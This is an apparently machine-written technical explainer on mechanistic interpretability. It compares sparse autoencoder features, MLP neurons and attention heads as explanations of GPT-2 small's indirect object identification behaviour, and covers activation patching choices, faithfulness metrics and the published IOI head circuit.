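# Explaining a language model's counterfactual behaviour with sparse autoencoder features

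## Background: heads, neurons, features and counterfactual tests

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Researchers who study language models usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts that produce it. A common test case is the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI). They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

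If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Some internal value must differ between the two sentences, and that difference must affect the output. Researchers have looked for this difference in attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the model itself. Since 2023 they have also looked in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that reconstructs the model's internal values from a few entries of a large learned dictionary.

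### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues studied, the vector has 768 entries. Twelve layers then revise it. Each layer contains an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. For one token, after layer i, it is

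r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention block and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the output of the MLP.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences and found that the right name's logit exceeded the repeated name's by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of the sentences. A gap of 3.56 on a single sentence would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

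Each attention block consists of attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer and 144 in total. A head moves information from one token's position to another's. One part of its computation determines which earlier positions it reads from, and a separate part determines what it copies from them. The IOI task depends on this movement because the model makes its prediction at the word "to", while the name "Mary" appears near the start of the sentence, and only attention heads move information between positions.

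An MLP works on one position at a time. Leaving aside a rescaling of its input, it computes

h = φ(W_in r + b_in), m = W_out h + b_out

where φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The middle vector h is typically four times as long as the residual stream's vector, so it has 3,072 entries per layer in GPT-2 small. Those entries are the MLP neurons.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

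Published comparisons use the word "neuron" for both MLP neurons and hidden dimensions, and which one they use affects their results. An MLP neuron is one entry of h, the vector after the nonlinearity and before the second matrix. A hidden dimension is one coordinate of any activation vector, such as the 300th entry of the residual stream.

There is a reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be easier to interpret than individual coordinates of the residual stream. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix connected to it, the model would behave identically, although each coordinate would now stand for something else. The architecture therefore doesn't make any of these coordinates special. The same argument doesn't apply to h, because φ acts on each entry separately, so training has some incentive to align meaningful quantities with individual MLP neurons. Interpretability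 researchers say that a vector like h has a privileged basis, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for the coordinates of such a vector. The distinction isn't absolute, since a common training algorithm seems to leave some information aligned with the residual stream's coordinates anyway. Even so, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found those coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

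Other papers use "neuron" more loosely. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines neurons in a footnote as the coordinates of any activation vector, with or without a preceding nonlinearity. Cunningham and colleagues label a plot of one residual-stream dimension as the "neuron basis". When such a paper reports that features outperform neurons, it may have compared them with hidden dimensions.

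The choice of unit can change a result a great deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They needed about a hundredth as many units when they used MLP neurons as when they used coordinates of the MLP's output.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and the dictionary

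Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron was active on an IOI sentence would tell researchers very little.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A feature here means a property of the input, such as "this token is a woman's name". Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were active most of the time, it kept the two most important, at right angles,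 and dropped the other three, but when each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them at narrower angles.

Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If the direction for "Mary" overlaps by a tenth with the direction for "HTTP request", every HTTP request produces a faint false signal of "Mary". When the two almost never occur together, a nonlinear function with a small negative offset can filter out the false signal with little loss.

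Bricken and colleagues tried to rule out superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition.

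They therefore left the language model as it was and looked for the features afterwards, as Cunningham and colleagues did independently. The method is dictionary learning. It assumes that each activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, and it tries to recover the list. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the SAE computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

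x̂ = Mᵀc = Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row fᵢ of the matrix M is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and the code cᵢ is the strength of that entry on the current token. An SAE feature is the direction together with its strength. The dictionary can be longer than the vector it rebuilds; Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises

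L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the codes and drives most of them to zero, with α setting its strength. The rows of M have fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the codes smaller and the rows longer.

A known defect of the L1 penalty is that it also shrinks codes that should be large. Two later designs avoid this. The TopK SAE, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest codes and sets the rest to zero. The JumpReLU SAE, introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), sets every code below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active codes directly.

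An SAE reconstructs x imperfectly, which matters for any causal claim. The part it misses, x − x̂, is called the reconstruction error. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open research model, this error accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Even a modest error can worsen the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the same model with an SAE's reconstruction of them, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

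The loss also contains no term for the language model's output, so the SAE learns directions that reconstruct the activation well, whether or not any later layer uses them.

### Activation patching on a pair of sentences

To find out which units matter, researchers intervene on them. They start from a counterfactual pair, two prompts that differ in one chosen respect so that the model should answer them differently:

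- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: "Mary")
- Counterfactual: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" (answer: "John")

The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Activation patching then takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs the counterfactual prompt and saves the internal values, and runs the base prompt to get the ordinary logit difference, here the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". In the third run the model processes the base prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one internal value with its saved counterpart from the counterfactual run. Everything downstream of that value recomputes as usual. Marks and colleagues write the effect of a unit u on an output measure m as

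effect(u) = m(base run with u set to its counterfactual value) − m(base run)

Suppose, for illustration, that the logit difference is +3.5 in the base run and −3.5 in the counterfactual run. Patching one attention head in the base run lowers the difference to +1.5, so the head's effect is −2.0, or two sevenths of the gap between the two runs. Researchers can patch an MLP neuron or an SAE feature in the same way and compare its effect with the head's. They can also copy activations in the other direction, from the base run into the counterfactual run, to see which components restore the answer "Mary".

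Patching differs from ablation, in which the researcher sets a value to zero or to its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ablation disturbs everything a unit carries, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. This makes patching precise, but it can miss components that the model needs for both prompts. For example, a head that detects that the sentence is in English, or that a name should come next, has much the same output in both runs. Patching it does almost nothing, even though the model may depend on it to answer at all.

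Once researchers have a list of units with large effects, they can study how those units feed into one another. A circuit is a subset of the model's units, with the connections between them, that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of attention heads for IOI and tested it by disabling heads outside the circuit and checking whether the model could still do the task.

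### Active units and causal units

Seeing that a unit is active during a behaviour is much easier than showing that it causes the behaviour. A feature that fires whenever "Mary" is the answer might drive the prediction, but it might equally be a record of the name that no later layer uses, or one of several copies.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small. An SAE trained on a late layer had features that fired strongly for one name and hardly at all for others, which made them excellent candidates by the usual standard of selectivity. Ablating one of them lowered the relevant score by about 0.7 logits, against an average logit difference of 3.73, so the features had some causal effect. But the model still gave the right name on 98% of prompts when fifteen were ablated at once. The most selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation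 of −0.56). The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, so the rest of the activation probably also contained information about the name. The test covered one small model and a pool of sixteen names, and the correlation in particular may not hold elsewhere.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap on a different task, judging statements true or false. It starts with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether a statement is true. The SAE features that best matched the probe were different from those that most affected the model's answer, and ablating features that only the probe used mainly changed the probe's output.

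### The claim of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues intervened on SAE features by patching them on IOI sentences in Pythia-410M, and concluded that their features locate the causes of counterfactual behaviour "to a finer degree than previous decompositions". Much of the later interest in feature-level explanations rests on claims of this kind, so exactly what they compared matters.

The previous decompositions in the experiment were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty. The experiment did not compare features with attention heads or MLP neurons. Elsewhere, the paper compares features with neurons on how easily a language model can describe them, but not on what they cause.

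The 2023 experiment supports the claim that SAE features do better than PCA, but it doesn't compare them with heads or MLP neurons. It therefore leaves open whether an SAE is worth using, since heads and neurons come with the model, while an SAE has to be trained and adds reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues report that MLP neurons give circuits as small as SAE features do, though on subject-verb agreement rather than IOI. Attention heads are harder to compare with features because a head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions at once, while a feature writes along one. Twenty features might well explain the behaviour in finer detail than twenty heads, or they might be fragments of what one head does.

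## Choosing the prompts, the measure and the replacement values

Before scoring any unit, researchers choose how the counterfactual prompt differs from the base prompt, which number summarises the change in output, and what value replaces the unit's own. The same unit can look essential or irrelevant depending on these choices, so anyone who claims that features locate causes better than attention heads do has to state what they chose.

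### What the counterfactual prompt changes

A model could solve an IOI sentence by tracking which names appear, their positions, and which one occurs twice. The table labels each version of the sentence with its three names in order, so "Mary, John, John" stands for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Change to the prompt | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the base prompt |
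|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | Mary, John, John | Mary | |
| New name for the indirect object | Alice, John, John | Alice | Which name is the answer |
| The two names swapped throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer and which is repeated, but not their positions |
| Order of the first two names | John, Mary, John | Mary | Where the answer stands |
| The other name repeated | Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is the answer and where it stands |
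| Three unrelated names | Alice, Bob, Carol | None | All the names, and the fact that one repeats |

Patching only detects units whose values differ between the two runs. Replacing Mary with Alice therefore detects units that carry the name itself, but misses a head that only encodes that the second name is the repeated one. Swapping Mary and John throughout also keeps the positions the same, but it changes the repeated name as well as the answer, so it can also detect units that carry the name the model should avoid.

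Reversing the order of the first two names leaves the answer as "Mary", so the two prompts don't form a counterfactual pair in the usual sense. The comparison is still useful because patching a single unit mixes the two sentences. Suppose a head's output in the reordered sentence marks the first name as the repeated one. Copied into the base run, where the first name is Mary, that output steers the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues used altered sentences of this kind to study four heads that detect the repetition. Changing the position information in those heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least 88% of the reduction from patching the later heads that depend on them. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name and very little about which name it is, which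 a prompt that changed both at once could not have shown.

Replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes nearly everything specific to the task while keeping the grammar. This works well for finding all the relevant units, but poorly for finding out what any one of them carries. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use a milder version that replaces only the second "John" with a random third name. They point out that this redefines the task, because the model now has to prefer the right name to a random one rather than simply produce the right name.

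The choice of counterfactual prompt can greatly affect the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts, copying its value from the base run into the counterfactual run. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When the counterfactual prompt repeated the other name and they measured effects by logit difference, they detected only one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the answer to the output. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

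Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these show what each unit tracks. They recommend a wide range of changes for confirming a finished circuit.

### Measuring the change in output

Most of this literature uses the logit difference. A head that raises the logit of every name equally has no effect on the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so the measure leaves out the parts of the model that only promote names in general. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, so a unit's contribution counts about the same whatever the other units are doing.

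The logit difference can mislead when researchers copy values from the base run into the counterfactual run. If the two runs have differences of +3.5 and −3.5, as before, a patch that only damages the model, so that it favours neither name, brings the difference to 0. This looks like half of a full recovery, although the patch supplied no information about the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

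Probability is easier to understand but less reliable. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides units that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's score. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the counterfactual run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the heads lowered it by 0.022, slightly less than the 0.027 drop required for detection, whereas the logit difference detected both heads.

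KL divergence compares the two runs' whole output distributions:

KL = Σₜ P_base(t) · ln(P_base(t) / P_patched(t))

where t ranges over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero only if the patched run gives the same probabilities as the base run, so it registers helpful and harmful units alike. It also registers changes that have nothing to do with Mary or John, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a". It suits researchers who want to reproduce all of a model's behaviour on the prompts, and it is less suited to the question of why one name beat the other.

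Accuracy is how often the model gives the right answer. A unit that moves the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 leaves accuracy unchanged, while one that moves it from 0.1 to −0.1 turns a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy also depends on what counts as an answer. Mueller and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B produced the right name on 71% of IOI prompts when it could output any token, but ranked the right name above the other one on all of them. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 92% and 100%. Accuracy makes more sense as a final check on a circuit than for finding the units in it.

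### What to put in a unit's place

The simplest replacement value is zero, which needs no second prompt. But zero is arbitrary for most units, and later layers may depend on a unit's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing attention heads gave noisy results. These objections are weaker for SAE features, since most features are already zero on most tokens.

Replacing an activation with its mean over a set of prompts removes the information that varies across the prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name repeats. They averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammatical role of each position constant. A mean can still be a value that the model never produces.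 For example, if the joint activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where none of the activations lie.

A value from the counterfactual run avoids this problem because the model produced it on a real sentence. It is the natural choice for explaining why one prompt gets "Mary" and the other "John". Its main drawback is that it needs matched prompts, which are easy to write for IOI but hard for open-ended behaviour. It also inserts information while removing the original. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". If a head's replacement value indicates that Mary is the repeated name, the logit difference falls partly because the model lost the right signal and partly because it received a wrong one. A counterfactual experiment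 introduces the wrong signal on purpose, but that signal inflates estimates of how much the model needs the head.

Li and Janson's alternative is a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. For a unit A they define

a* = argminₐ Eₓ[ L(M(x; A = a), M(x)) ]

where M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x; A = a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the distance between them. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it tells later layers nothing about the current one. It also does no more damage, on average, than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture can't do better on average than its best member.

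For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, replacing the output with the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using the mean, and 89% as much as using a value from a matched sentence with other names. By this measure, most of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the zero, not from losing the component's information. The optimised constant also ranked components much as the matched values did (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero). However, researchers have to train the constants for each task, and the best constants change with the circuit. Retraining them takes too much compute for search methods that test thousands of candidate circuits one by one.

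### Faithfulness and completeness

The same choices carry over to scoring a whole circuit C. Let m(C) be the average logit difference after ablating everything outside the circuit, m(M) that of the full model, and m(∅) that of the model with every unit ablated. The formula that Mueller and colleagues adopt for faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.5, ablating everything gives −0.5, and the circuit alone gives 2.7. Then faithfulness is (2.7 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the gap in logit difference between the fully ablated model and the full model.

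Some papers leave out m(∅) and report the plain ratio, here 2.7 / 3.5 = 0.77. Wang and colleagues reported a ratio of this kind, 87%, for their IOI circuit. Either version can fall below 0 or exceed 1. A circuit that omits the heads that suppress the right name can score above 1, so a score of exactly 1 may mean only that the effects of some omissions cancelled those of others.

Completeness reverses the test. The researcher ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, written M∖C:

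completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the logit difference is 0.3 after ablating the circuit in the example above, completeness is (0.3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.2. Zero is best, because it means that the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit. But a low score doesn't prove that the circuit contains the whole mechanism. Mueller and colleagues note that ablating part of a mechanism is often enough to ruin performance. If a task needs five units in sequence and the circuit contains only one of them, ablating that one brings completeness to zero.

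Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| to stay small when any subset K of the circuit's units is removed from both the circuit C and the full model M. Their circuit appeared to pass when they tested random subsets, but a search for the worst subsets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference.

### How much the scores move

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept three published circuits fixed and changed only the way of testing them. For the IOI circuit they used the plain ratio of logit differences, and they varied four things:

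- They ablated either whole heads or single connections (edges) between components. Edges gave substantially higher scores.
- They replaced values with either the mean over 100 three-name prompts or the value from one such prompt. The single-prompt values gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- They either respected the token positions at which the circuit's heads are supposed to act, or ignored them. Ignoring them lowered the scores.
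- They either averaged the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues had, or divided for each prompt and then averaged. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores.

The original score was 87%, but some combinations produced scores above 100% and others produced scores below 0%. The combination of edges and specified positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, had a median score well above 100%. Scores also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

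Even with the method fixed, the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual prompts. The interquartile range reached 50%, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a small number can produce such outliers. For example, if the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%.

A circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, in the open model Pythia-2.8B, shows the role of the replacement value especially clearly. With everything replaced by its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because those values always pointed to a wrong sport. (The circuit's discoverers had only wanted to find where recall happens,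 so this doesn't refute them.)

Miller and colleagues argue that no one can say which ablation method gives the true score until someone specifies the task. They support this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly, because its weights were compiled from a program rather than learned. The transformer outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the position information, so by that test it belongs to the circuit, but replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it doesn't. Earlier work had found that three automatic search methods all failed to fully recover the zero-ablation circuit. All three methods had used values from other inputs, and when Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit in the same way,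 the methods recovered it perfectly.

With zero ablation, an explanation of IOI must cover everything the model needs to output "Mary", including whatever makes it output a name. With mean or counterfactual values, it only has to cover how the model picks the right name. Li and Janson favour optimised constants, partly because these make the hand-built IOI circuit look nearly optimal for its size, while other replacement values make it look poor. That argument assumes that the hand-built circuit is good, which is part of what the score is supposed to test. Features and heads can be compared without settling this dispute, as long as the prompts, measure and replacement value are the same for both.

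### Causes that single replacements miss

All of these methods take a unit to be a cause if changing it changes the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test misses some causes systematically. The clearest case is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient by themselves. Suppose two units a and b feed an output

m = min(a + b, 1)

and both equal 1 on the base prompt. Then m = min(2, 1) = 1. Setting a to 0 gives min(1, 1) = 1, and so does setting b to 0. Each unit's effect is zero, yet setting both to 0 brings m down to 0. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, contains the rule that if the output is unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". Here that rule would clear both units, although together they account for the whole output.

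Faithfulness doesn't reveal the problem either, because a circuit containing only a scores a perfect 1. The problem shows up in the completeness score, which is 1, the worst possible, because b alone still produces the full output after a is removed.

Patching in the other direction helps in this case, because if both units start at 0, setting either to 1 restores the output. But it fails when the output needs both units, as with m = max(a + b − 1, 0). Removing either unit then destroys the output, but restoring only one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend testing in both directions, as does Mueller. Even both tests can fail if the output needs any two of three units, because neither removing one from the base run nor restoring one in the counterfactual run changes the output.

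It is unclear how often this happens in real language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one, and that parallel causes usually add up, so that each has some visible effect. Researchers have documented a related pattern, in which a backup takes over only after the main unit fails. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Heimersheim and Nanda expect such backups to hide only part of a unit's effect in most cases, citing a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is often enough to notice, but researchers usually discard units that score below some threshold, and the reduction can put a unit below it. Mueller warns that if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others,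 single-unit tests will under-report those kinds in particular.

Mueller's other objection is that causal dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same thing happens in a network if B = A and the output is B − A. Changing B alone changes the output, and changing A changes B, but changing A leaves the output at zero.

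A search that keeps only units that affect the final output can therefore omit units that explain how an important intermediate value arises. In Mueller's example from Pythia-70M, an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output logits. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. However, including such local causes makes the graph much larger and adds some features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbers inside citations.

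The direct remedy for overdetermination is to test units jointly. In the min(a + b, 1) case, ablating both units together reveals an effect that ablating either alone misses. Researchers can feasibly test all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but not all 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one unit at a time, and more varied prompts, on which redundant units may behave differently. To find backups, researchers can disable the units they have already found and search again. Joint testing is much harder with SAE features, because a single dictionary of 131,072 features contains about 8.6 billion pairs.

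## How attention heads explain the name task

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI task in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. They sorted these heads into seven classes and identified the position in the sentence where each class acts. The table applies their scheme to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

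| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
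| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11, including 9.0 and 11.9 | final "to" | Varies | Mostly takes over when the name movers are disabled |

### From the repeated name to the answer

Heads can influence one another in three ways, which follow from how attention works. A head computes a query vector q at the current position t, and a key vector k and a value vector v at each position s up to and including t. In GPT-2 small these vectors have 64 entries. The head's attention to position s, and its output at position t, are

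A(t, s) = softmaxₛ( q(t) · k(s) / √64 )

output(t) = W_O Σₛ A(t, s) v(s)

The softmax makes the attention weights positive and sum to one, and the matrix W_O maps the weighted sum of values into the residual stream. Later heads compute their queries, keys and values from this stream, so an earlier head can change where a later head attends (through its queries or keys) or what it copies (through its values).

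In the example sentence, the model has to detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads do this by attending to the first "John". Induction heads rely on a previous-token head, which has already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", an induction head uses this record to attend to "went". In ordinary text, this mechanism helps the model continue a repeated phrase, because a word that followed "John" once may well follow it again. In the IOI circuit, its output mainly marks the position of the first "John".

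At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy information about the repeated name. This information enters the name movers' queries and turns their attention away from "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the output.

Wang and colleagues checked that name movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

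### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't establish that one head acts through another. If a researcher patches head 7.9, every later head receives a changed input, and the measured effect combines all the routes from 7.9 to the output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to isolate one route. To measure how 7.9 affects the output through the query of name mover 9.9, they would:

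1. Run the model on the base prompt and on a counterfactual prompt with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the base prompt again with 7.9 set to its counterfactual output and all other heads frozen at their base outputs, and record the query that 9.9 would now compute.
3. Run the base prompt once more, replacing only that query with the recorded one and letting everything downstream recompute.

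The effect of the path is the change in logit difference in the last run. Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through them. The MLPs are recomputed in the second step, so the "direct" path from one head to another includes the effects of the MLPs between them.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found three heads that substantially raised the logit difference (the name movers) and two that lowered it (the negative name movers). They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They traced the S-inhibition heads' values back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads.

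This explanation implies that the model should struggle if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. Inserting the same kind of sentence about John left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the failures. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

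The account leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues could disable any single MLP except the first without much harm, but disabling all the later ones together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore do the task only with help from MLPs whose contribution nobody had worked out.

### Backup heads and negative heads

Wang and colleagues reran path patching on the damaged model to identify the backups that took over from the disabled name movers, and picked eight heads that now had a large direct effect. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call this selection arbitrary because it depended on a 2% cut-off in effect size. They guess that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

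The negative name movers work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain one of them, head 10.7, with a mechanism that isn't specific to names. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. When they removed everything the head does except this, they preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which also occurs earlier, so the head suppresses it like any other copied word. This usually helps the model avoid naive repetition, but in IOI the repeated name is the right answer.

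Copy suppression also explains part of the compensation after someone disables the name movers. The prediction of "Mary" weakens, so the negative heads have less to suppress, and the score of "Mary" recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to this. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers stop. The trigger for this response is less clear. Most backup heads hardly reacted when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary", so the trigger must lie mainly in some other part of that output.

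The amount of compensation can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for head 9.9 grew steadily over much of a fine-tuning run, and tentatively attributes this to an increase in the number of backup heads.

### How well the 26 heads hold up

The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored consistently higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("John and Mary … John") than on those that mention it second.

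Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative heads and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. It was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone would not have justified the extra heads, but it was much less complete. When they removed random sets of heads from both the smaller circuit and the full model, the model still did the task much better because it had backups that the circuit lacked. The 26-head circuit failed this test only when the sets were chosen to expose its gaps. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because these sets include heads from several of the seven classes, it is hard to say what the circuit is missing.

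Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For a head v in circuit C, with F as the average logit difference, the researcher looks for a set K of other heads in the circuit that makes

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

large. Removing K first matters because redundancy can hide what v does. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, for example, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24, and with only 8.10 left in place it was 1.01. The score of 8.10 is therefore 0.77, or 22% of the full model's logit difference.

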